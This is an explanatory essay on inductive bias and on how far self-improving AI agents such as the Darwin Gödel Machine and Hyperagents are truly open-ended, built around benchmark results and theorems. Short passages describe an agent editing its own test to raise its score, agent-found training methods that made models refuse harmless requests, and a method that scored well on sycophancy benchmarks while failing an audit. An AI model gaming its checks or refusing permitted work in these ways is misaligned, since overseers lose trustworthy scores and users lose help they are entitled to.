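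Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a binary sequence by writing down, at each step, the digit the predictor considers less likely, or either digit if it gives them equal chances. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some other program predicts it perfectly. The original predictor gave each digit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step, and its total loss relative to the other program grows without limit.

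Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can be computable and also match every computable predictor, as a universal predictor should. So for any program that a search could use to predict which candidates will turn out well, there are cases where another program that runs in about the same time would predict far better.

### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

A penalty is small at 100 bits but large at a billion. A specialised weather model draws on decades of records, and a program that contained all of them would be very long. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving programs access to everything the predictor already has. They picture an AI system inside a computer connected to the internet, where a short command can download a large model or dataset. They call the total information within reach an *information vantage point*, and their version of Solomonoff induction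 favours programs that are short when they can use that information.

They illustrate the idea with the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no resources would need the whole play to specify it, someone with a decompression program would need a smaller file, and someone with an internet connection would need only a web address. For a person who knows the play by heart, the title is enough. Simplicity in this sense means accessibility, so it varies with the observer.

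Their main theorem limits how much any rival can win by. Write $q$ for the information already available and $x$ for the data to predict. Then

$$\text{loss of the universal predictor} - \text{loss of rival } p \;\le\; I^q(p : x) + \text{a constant},$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what $q$ already reveals. The constant depends on the reference computer but not on the data or the rival.

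Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses, and a rival predictor's code lists the first 300. The rival loses 700 bits, one for each toss not on its list, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000. The 300-bit lead equals the extra information in the rival's code. If the results were already on a website that the universal predictor could access, a short program could look them up, and the rival would have almost no lead.

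An earlier form of the bound used the length of the rival's code, which could be misleading. A rival's code can be infinitely long because it contains an endless list of random digits unrelated to the data. The list is useless to the rival, and the new bound does not count it.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't create such an advantage. A 50-bit program, with or without random choices, writes predictors that contain on average at most about 50 bits of extra information about the data. An engineer can give a system useful information only if they already have it.

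This is their answer to the puzzle of the straight line and the cubic, which both fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11. We can easily write a program that settles on the straight line after the first observation. We can't pick out that particular cubic until we have seen all three, because doing so earlier would mean writing the observations into the program.

### Does this escape the need for a bias?

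The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-letter command for the cubic, the cubic is simpler than the straight line. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that one can interpret any probability distribution as a preference for simplicity, by designing a code that gives the most likely things the shortest names.

Defenders of Solomonoff's original method can reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, since a translator between two languages has a fixed length. They can reply to the objection that the method is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they can't use both replies, because no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run. Anyone who relies on one can no longer argue that the choice of language doesn't matter.

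Ebtekar and colleagues' version handles the language problem better because the vantage point can contain interpreters for every language the observer knows. An observer who knows a better language than the reference computer's can reach it with a short instruction. But the arrangement of the stored information now matters as much as the choice of language did before. They mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, which would be useless as a source because directions to any one book would be as complex as the book itself. A library would help only if it privileged some books, for example by placing *Hamlet* on an altar. Two observers with different libraries will have different biases, and the theorem provides no way to rank the libraries.

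They accept that nobody can compute their method, and offer it as an ideal for a predictor with unlimited computing power. It may be a useful standard, like frictionless motion in physics, but it doesn't give any actual search a neutral start.

Wolpert's objection that such work simply assumes a distribution over problems applies to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011). Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorems would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience. They say Solomonoff induction succeeds by assuming only that the world has some structure, without specifying which type. But the method does assume a distribution, because it gives every computable structure a definite weight. Their appeal to experience doesn't answer the objection, because past success can't be the ultimate justification for a bias if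 the no-free-lunch result covers learning to learn.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every learner needs a bias that doesn't come from data, and they admit that their predictor may not be accurate. Their claim is more cautious: no realistic rival will do much better, whatever the data. If all sequences are weighted equally, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the one that always answers fifty-fifty, and the universal predictor does slightly worse. The case for universal induction therefore depends on caring more about falling behind realistic rivals than about the average over all sequences. Most people do, but that preference doesn't follow from the mathematics.

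### Do neural networks already prefer simplicity?

If real data are mostly simple in the languages people use, a learner with a general preference for simple patterns should do well on many unrelated problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this explains much of the success of neural networks. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Simple data are rare among all possible data, since at most one binary string in 512 has a description ten or more digits shorter than itself. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems is therefore almost entirely over patternless data, from which no method could learn.

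Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets differ from random ones. For most of the datasets they tried, trained networks compressed the labels to well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned, although the tables had no visual structure. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that short formulas could generate. This bias was stronger in larger versions, and even untrained networks had some of it.

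A preference for short descriptions also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a rule takes $K$ digits to describe in a language chosen beforehand, and a learner has $n$ examples. Then, with probability $1-\delta$, the rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 digits and 50,000 examples, this is about 8 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee holds for any language, including one with a special command for the cubic, so it can't identify a suitable language. In a badly chosen language, no short rule will fit the examples. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the examples.

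These experiments are now old, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. Ebtekar and colleagues review later work that points the same way. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide network with randomly set connections is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Jacot argued in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's connections is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. It isn't clear whether practical training keeps that measure small, or whether the preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general.

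In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to imitate Solomonoff induction, using only the output of randomly generated programs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any behaviour on unseen inputs is consistent with the training data, so the network must have had a suitable bias before training to succeed on new inputs. They also object that Goldblum and colleagues' case rests on past success, which can't justify a bias without assuming another.

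A neural network used as a judge or a generator in a search has a bias before it has seen any data. The bias seems broad, and it suits many of the problems people have tried.

### Measuring novelty by compression

Compression also offers a way to compare behaviours without choosing their features by hand. In 2009, Faustino Gomez proposed applying it to evolving agents. The program records what each agent does as a string and uses the *normalised compression distance* between two strings $x$ and $y$,

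$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

where $C$ is the size of a string after compression and $xy$ is the two strings joined together. If two records each compress to 400 bytes and the joined record compresses to 500, the distance is (500 − 400)/400 = 0.25. If the records have nothing in common, the joined record takes about 800 bytes and the distance is about 1.

A novelty search using this distance would not need a designer to decide that stopping points or foot contacts matter. The distance is the closest to neutral of the measures so far, but someone still has to decide what to record, and the compressor is a description language that favors some patterns over others. Many compressors look for repeated passages. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid world, the helpful description merged positions such as (10, 60) and (60, 10), which had the same prospects. A compressor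 would treat records of those positions as similar only if its designer had thought of swapping the coordinates.

Noise is another problem. An agent that moves at random produces a record that hardly compresses, and two such records have nothing in common, so every random agent is about as far as possible from every other. A search that rewards this distance could fill its archive with agents that move at random, like the robot that scored by spinning on the spot. A distance based on the shortest possible programs instead of a practical compressor would have the same problem, and no computer could calculate it.

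### Does evolution need information put in beforehand?

Dembski and Marks apply the need for a bias to biology. They argue that a search that beats neutral sampling owes its advantage to information that existed beforehand, and that finding a good search is at least as hard as finding the target. Part of this argument is mathematically sound. Suppose the searches in a collection hit a target, on average, with the neutral chance $p$. Then at most a share $p/q$ of them can have a chance of $q$ or more. If $p$ is one in a million, at most two searches in a million succeed at least half the time, so picking a search at random from the collection and running it gives no advantage over sampling at random.

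Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model supports part of this, since a population spread evenly over all functions never learned to handle a new input. But they draw a different conclusion, because no realistic population would start out evenly spread. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even in the primordial soup, so functions that simple circuits can compute would be more common than others. Evolution could then generalise in a world that rewards such functions, and each generation would have a better starting point than the last.

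The numbers in the toy model help to separate the bias that had to be there at the start from the bias that selection added. In an even population, the function that returns its input has a share of about 1 in $2 \times 10^{24}$. Raising this to 1 in 1,000 is a gain of about 71 bits on Dembski and Marks's scale. That figure measures only how far the population is from an even spread, and it is no evidence that anyone arranged the difference. Over the first three days, the environment removes every creature that gives a wrong answer. This selection raises the share to about 87 per cent, adding about 10 bits that were not in the population beforehand.

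Dembski and Marks could ask why chemistry favours simple circuits. To extend their argument to that question, they would need a probability distribution over possible laws of chemistry before they could call laws like ours unlikely. Their usual baseline, uniform sampling, requires a list of possibilities, and nobody has a list of possible chemistries.

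## Does the need for bias weaken or sharpen the criticism of open-ended agents?

A search cannot learn its first bias from experience, and no starting bias is neutral on every list of candidates. An AI agent that its makers call open-ended must therefore favour some outcomes from the start. Defenders can use this to dismiss the criticism that such agents have a hidden objective, but critics can also use it to make that criticism more exact.

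### The case that it weakens the criticism

Suppose a company wants to improve its coding agent and is choosing between two methods. One keeps an archive of earlier versions and sometimes builds on a weak one, while the other always builds on the best version so far. Both methods favour some kinds of agent over others, as would anything else the company might try, because any search that beats neutral sampling on some targets does worse on others. A critic who objects to the archive method on these grounds therefore doesn't help the company choose.

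This argument is a sufficient reply to criticism that only points out a bias, but not to criticism that a system has been falsely described. If a developer claims that a system favours nothing, a single bias refutes the claim, even if rival systems are biased too. Systems that share a limitation can also have it to very different degrees, so one system's bias may still make it unsuitable for a particular task.

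### The case that it sharpens the criticism

The theorems require a useful search to favour something, but leave open what. A search that puts half its effort into one target satisfies them, and so does a search that spreads its effort over sixteen. A critic can therefore accept that every system needs a bias and still ask four questions about the one in front of them:

1. What did someone settle before the search began?
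2. How narrow is that choice, meaning how much would the discoveries change under another reasonable one?
3. Who made the choice, and what did they have in mind?
4. Can the search's results change it?

The last question on the list differs from the first. People choose both the starting code and the test for a self-rewriting agent in advance, but the agent may be able to change only the code.

A critic can push these questions too far. If results can change the test, some rule determines how, and the critic can ask whether results can change that rule too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that adding another system to improve the one that does the improving "merely shifts the issue upward". Some rule will always stay fixed, so objecting that something in an agent never changes is as empty as objecting that it has a bias. The critic has to name the fixed part and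 show that it makes a difference.

A fixed part isn't always a fault, either. An agent that could edit its own test could raise its score by making the test easier, and Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the evaluation fixed makes their experiments safer. Asking who made a choice is less informative than the other questions, since a search behaves the same way whether its bias was deliberate or accidental. Knowing who made it mainly helps to find blind spots. For example, a test that programmers assemble from software projects is unlikely to measure whether an agent explains its work clearly.

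### Which wordings of the critique survive?

| Wording | Does it distinguish one search from another? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a bias." | No, every search that beats neutral sampling has one. | Nothing |
| "Something in it never changes." | No, some rule is always left over. | Nothing |
| "It has an objective." | Only once the critic says which of the three senses is meant. | Depends on the sense |
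| "It can only improve at what this benchmark rewards." | Yes | Try its discoveries on tasks from elsewhere |
| "With another benchmark, it would have found other things." | Yes | Run the search again with another benchmark |

The claim that agents improve only at what the benchmark rewards is too strong if taken literally. An agent selected for repairing Python programs may also get better at C++. A more defensible claim is that the search can detect an improvement only if it raises the score. Any other benefit is a by-product, and experiments are needed to find out whether such by-products occur.

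### The Darwin Gödel Machine, part by part

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

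1. Pick a parent from the archive of agents.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and archive it if it can still edit code.

Over 80 cycles, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which asks for changes to existing Python projects. On Polyglot, whose tasks cover several programming languages and mostly involve a single file, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents could view and replace part of a file instead of all of it. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best attempt.

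The benchmark score is the part most open to criticism, because the researchers chose it and it stays fixed whatever the results. They also use it as a proxy for the agent's ability to improve itself, assuming that self-improvement is a coding task like the others. Zhang and colleagues agree that their system's self-improvement is "tied to a single objective", and suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, as a truly open-ended process would.

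The quality of the benchmark matters too. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked were solvable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In February, OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, mainly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, so the search gets no credit for finding them. The faults probably matter less when comparing versions of the system, because every version faced the same tests.

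The rule for choosing parents combines the score with a count of offspring. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and has $n$ children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.047. The weaker agent becomes the more likely parent only once the stronger one has ten working children.

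Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it depends on how many children an agent has, not on how much it differs from other agents. Two childless agents with equal scores get the same weight, even if one is nearly a copy of its parent and the other works in a completely new way. Novelty search would distinguish between them. The Darwin Gödel Machine spreads its attempts over many agents, but its selection rule does not favor new kinds of agent.

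The archive is much less restrictive. It admits any agent that runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores. In the SWE-bench run, the ancestors of the final best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
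| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but this is weak evidence for stepping stones, because that version also could not go back after a bad change. The version that always builds on the best agent is a cleaner test. It could go back, and it still finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is only 4 tasks out of 50, but it is probably real, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent on that benchmark, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

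The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen and wrote every change in both experiments, so its habits limited what the search could try. Human designers of coding agents would recognise most of the features it came up with, as one might expect of a model trained on human code. Since both experiments used the same model, they can't show how much the discoveries depended on it.

An agent may rewrite any of its own Python code, and Python can express any computation. This large search space does not make the bias broad, because one model and one score guided all 80 attempts. The agent also cannot edit the archive's rules, the parent formula or the tests.

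Some researchers call a search "open-ended" when only its set of candidates grows. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a language model keeps making new kinds of design reachable, while a separate model predicts each design's reward. One of its tasks is to find antibodies with low binding energy, and that goal stays fixed as the set of candidates grows.

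### Do its improvements carry over?

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each experiment and tested it with a different model or on the other benchmark. The gains in this table are in percentage points.

| Agent evolved on | Changed for the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Nothing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
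| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Nothing | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

*Darwin Gödel Machine* concludes that its agents' improvements generalise across models and benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench gained almost as much on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself, so the claim that the system can improve only at what its benchmark rewards is false in this case.

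The agent from Polyglot, by contrast, had evolved with o3-mini taking the tests, and it gained little more than a point with either Claude model. This may be because the search mostly fixed things that o3-mini got wrong, since the Claude models started at more than twice o3-mini's score. The agent's small gain on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because the starting score of 20.0 per cent is the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model probably changed along with the benchmark.

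The same system therefore produced fairly general improvements on one benchmark and narrow ones on the other, and nobody could have predicted this from its design. All these tests also involve only coding. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) argues that benchmark gains in such systems do not establish improvement outside the tested tasks.

A fixed benchmark also limits how long improvement can continue. Zhu and Van Roy's definition of open-endedness requires the information behind an agent's rewards to keep growing. They prove that it can't grow forever if the agent has finitely many options, because a fixed amount of information is enough to identify the best one. The same limit applies to a finite set of coding tasks with answers of limited length, since a finite list of answers would earn full marks. Accordingly, the Darwin Gödel Machine does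 not let an agent that solves every task become a parent. A search with a reward can be open-ended under Zhu and Van Roy's definition, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's search is not, because its test is finite.

### Successors that can change more of themselves

Later systems have loosened some of the fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses clade-level metaproductivity, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains as the combined performance of all an agent's descendants. An agent that performs badly still gets credit if its descendants perform well. This is an attempt to measure how useful an agent is as a stepping stone, but performance still means performance on the benchmark.

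*Hyperagents* addresses a different restriction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. The newer system puts the code that solves tasks and the code that makes changes into one program and lets the agent edit all of it.

Zhang and colleagues ran this system on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on unseen test tasks, from 0 to 1.

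| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original system's failure shows how much of its bias towards coding was in the fixed procedure. Customising the procedure by hand removed most of the disadvantage, and the remaining differences from Hyperagents were not statistically significant. The advantage of Hyperagents is that nobody has to customise the procedure.

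The most interesting result suggests that a search can improve its own bias. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, froze their change-making code, and used it on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 cycles, it raised the score by 0.620, even when it started from the original task-solving code. The original change-making code achieved a median gain of zero. The transferred code had acquired general methods, such as keeping a record of which versions did well and notes on why. Results on the earlier tasks had changed part of the system's bias, and the change was useful on a task that had played no part in producing it.

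This gain is partly a gain in speed. After 200 cycles in which the change-making code could evolve, systems that started from the transferred agents reached 0.640 and systems that started from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. Some of the early gain also came from learning the required answer format, because the starting agent scored zero for getting the format wrong.

The tasks, the evaluation and the underlying models remain fixed, as does the way parents are chosen in the main experiments. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the Darwin Gödel Machine works to a fixed specification, a single unchanging program could simulate its whole run, including the growing archive and every edit to the part that makes improvements. Self-rewriting therefore does not by itself take a system beyond what a fixed program could do, though this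 result does not address how quickly the system improves.

### A language model that judges what is interesting

Replacing the benchmark with a judge would avoid tying the search to one score. OMNI ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness") uses a language model as the judge of what people find interesting, so nobody has to write a formula for it. Jenny Zhang, the lead researcher on the Darwin Gödel Machine, developed OMNI with Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune.

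The bias in such a system lies mostly in the model that judges what is interesting. The system's designers choose this model and its instructions, but its judgments depend largely on the text and feedback that its developers trained it on. This bias is probably much broader than a coding benchmark's, because people find many different things interesting. It is also harder to inspect. Anyone can read a benchmark's tasks, but finding out what the model ignores requires showing it many examples and comparing its choices with people's.

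The search's results do not improve the judge, so if the judge overlooks a promising kind of task, nothing in the search will correct that mistake. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC among systems whose agents do not rewrite the mechanism that improves them.

### Adding a novelty filter to a fixed score

Combining a judge of novelty with a benchmark is a compromise between the two approaches. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They built AI agents with Claude Opus 4.8 that invent training methods to correct a particular fault in a smaller language model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) or power seeking. Each method's score depends on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes on several benchmarks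 at once.

Left alone, the agents kept returning to a few ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for these two faults with one change. A second language model, with web access, rated how surprising each proposed method would be to a researcher who knew the literature. The agents could train a model only with methods that scored above 60 out of 100. The benchmarks and the scoring stayed the same.

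| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, without filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with filter | Better | About the same |
| Behaviour in a separate audit with filter | Worse | Much better |

The rise in novelty is expected, since the filter rejects everything below 60. The last two rows are more informative. In the audit, an AI model holds difficult conversations with the trained model to provoke bad behaviour. For power seeking, the method found with the filter was far safer in the audit than the one found without it, although their benchmark scores were similar. For sycophancy, the method found with the filter had a higher benchmark score but barely improved on the untrained model in the audit.

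The filter therefore broadened what the agents tried without changing what counted as success. On sycophancy, the wider search helped them find a method that worked better on the benchmarks than on the behaviour the benchmarks were supposed to measure. The experiment ran one filtered search for each fault, which is too few to tell which outcome is more typical.

The judge also differs from Lehman and Stanley's measure of novelty because it compares a method with published work rather than with the search's own archive. As described, the filter would therefore let the same surprising idea through twice.

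### Can a system drop optimisation altogether?

RECLAIM, Zare's framework in which programs compete for computing energy, goes furthest in trying to remove the objective. Zare argues that because no human evaluator sets a goal, a program cannot meet the goal's literal terms while defeating its purpose. Zare compares the researcher to a forester who lets the trees grow by themselves.

The same comparison shows that bias remains in the researcher's choices. A forester controls the soil, water, light and choice of seeds, and by Zare's account a researcher would design the environment, set its physical laws and supply the first population. The researcher would also choose the kinds of mutation, which alter a program's internal structure, connections and parameters. If the researcher doubled the energy each calculation uses, smaller programs would tend to survive, although nobody had set small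 size as a goal.

Zare also predicts what the system will produce, including specialised regions like those of the brain's cortex, analogical reasoning, and separate fast and slow modes of thought. If the prediction is right, the design strongly favours those outcomes over the many other ways programs might survive. The results can change the population and, through competition, the conditions each program faces, but not the energy rule.

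The claim about gaming the goal is correct in a narrow sense, since a program can't exploit a human instruction that doesn't exist. But anyone using the programs would still need them to do something useful, and survival might not require that. RECLAIM is untested, so no one knows how narrow its bias is. Running the same world under several energy rules would be a good first test.

### Experiments that tell a narrow bias from a broad one

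Researchers can run the same kind of test on any system by changing one fixed part, repeating the whole search, and seeing whether the discoveries change. Chen and colleagues did this with three parts of their own system.

In one experiment, three teams of eight agents looked for ways to make a model refuse harmful requests, and the teams differed only in the benchmark used to score their work. The median agent's best method closed 69.3, 24.2 and 79.2 per cent of the gap on the three benchmarks. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the team had not used. Methods that made the model refuse harmless requests also scored highly on two of the benchmarks, so a separate check had to reject them. The critic's wording closely fits these searches, because each improved at what its benchmark rewarded and at little else.

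A search that scored methods on several benchmarks together did better. For all ten faults in the study, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents and the training budget were the same, so the broader score probably caused the improvement.

Another experiment, on sycophancy, varied which methods the agents could use. When they could use only ordinary training on example answers, with any data they liked, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Also allowing a technique that keeps the trained model's predictions close to those of a reference version raised this to 18.7 per cent, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single search, but the differences are large. A designer who had allowed only ordinary training might have concluded that the agents were poor researchers.

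The starting ideas mattered much less. Chen and colleagues gave five agents either five different human ideas, one shared idea or none, and repeated each arrangement seven times. They measured how evenly the proposals were spread over eight families of method. Teams with five ideas began with a spread equivalent to using 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all the teams were at about 1.3. The language model and the score seem to have pulled the search back to the same place, so a designer who wanted more variety would do better to change one of those.

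Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the Darwin Gödel Machine by repeating the search with only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all the languages. It did somewhat worse on the other languages, but still beat the starting agent there by a wide margin. They also repeated the search without an archive, and with every new agent built on the best one so far. These comparisons show how each change affects the scores, but not whether the agents end up with different features. A fuller test would repeat the search several times on each benchmark, using the same model throughout, and compare the features of the resulting agents. Suppose two SWE-bench runs typically share six features out of ten. If a SWE-bench run and a Polyglot run share five, the choice of benchmark hardly matters, but if they share only one, the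 benchmark largely determines what the system discovers.

Repeated runs on the same benchmark are essential, because random variation could otherwise look like an effect of the change. They are also slow, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Polyglot would be a faster place to start, and the researchers have already repeated that experiment three times. They could keep Polyglot fixed, let a different language model write the changes, and check whether the new agents still end up with the same tools.
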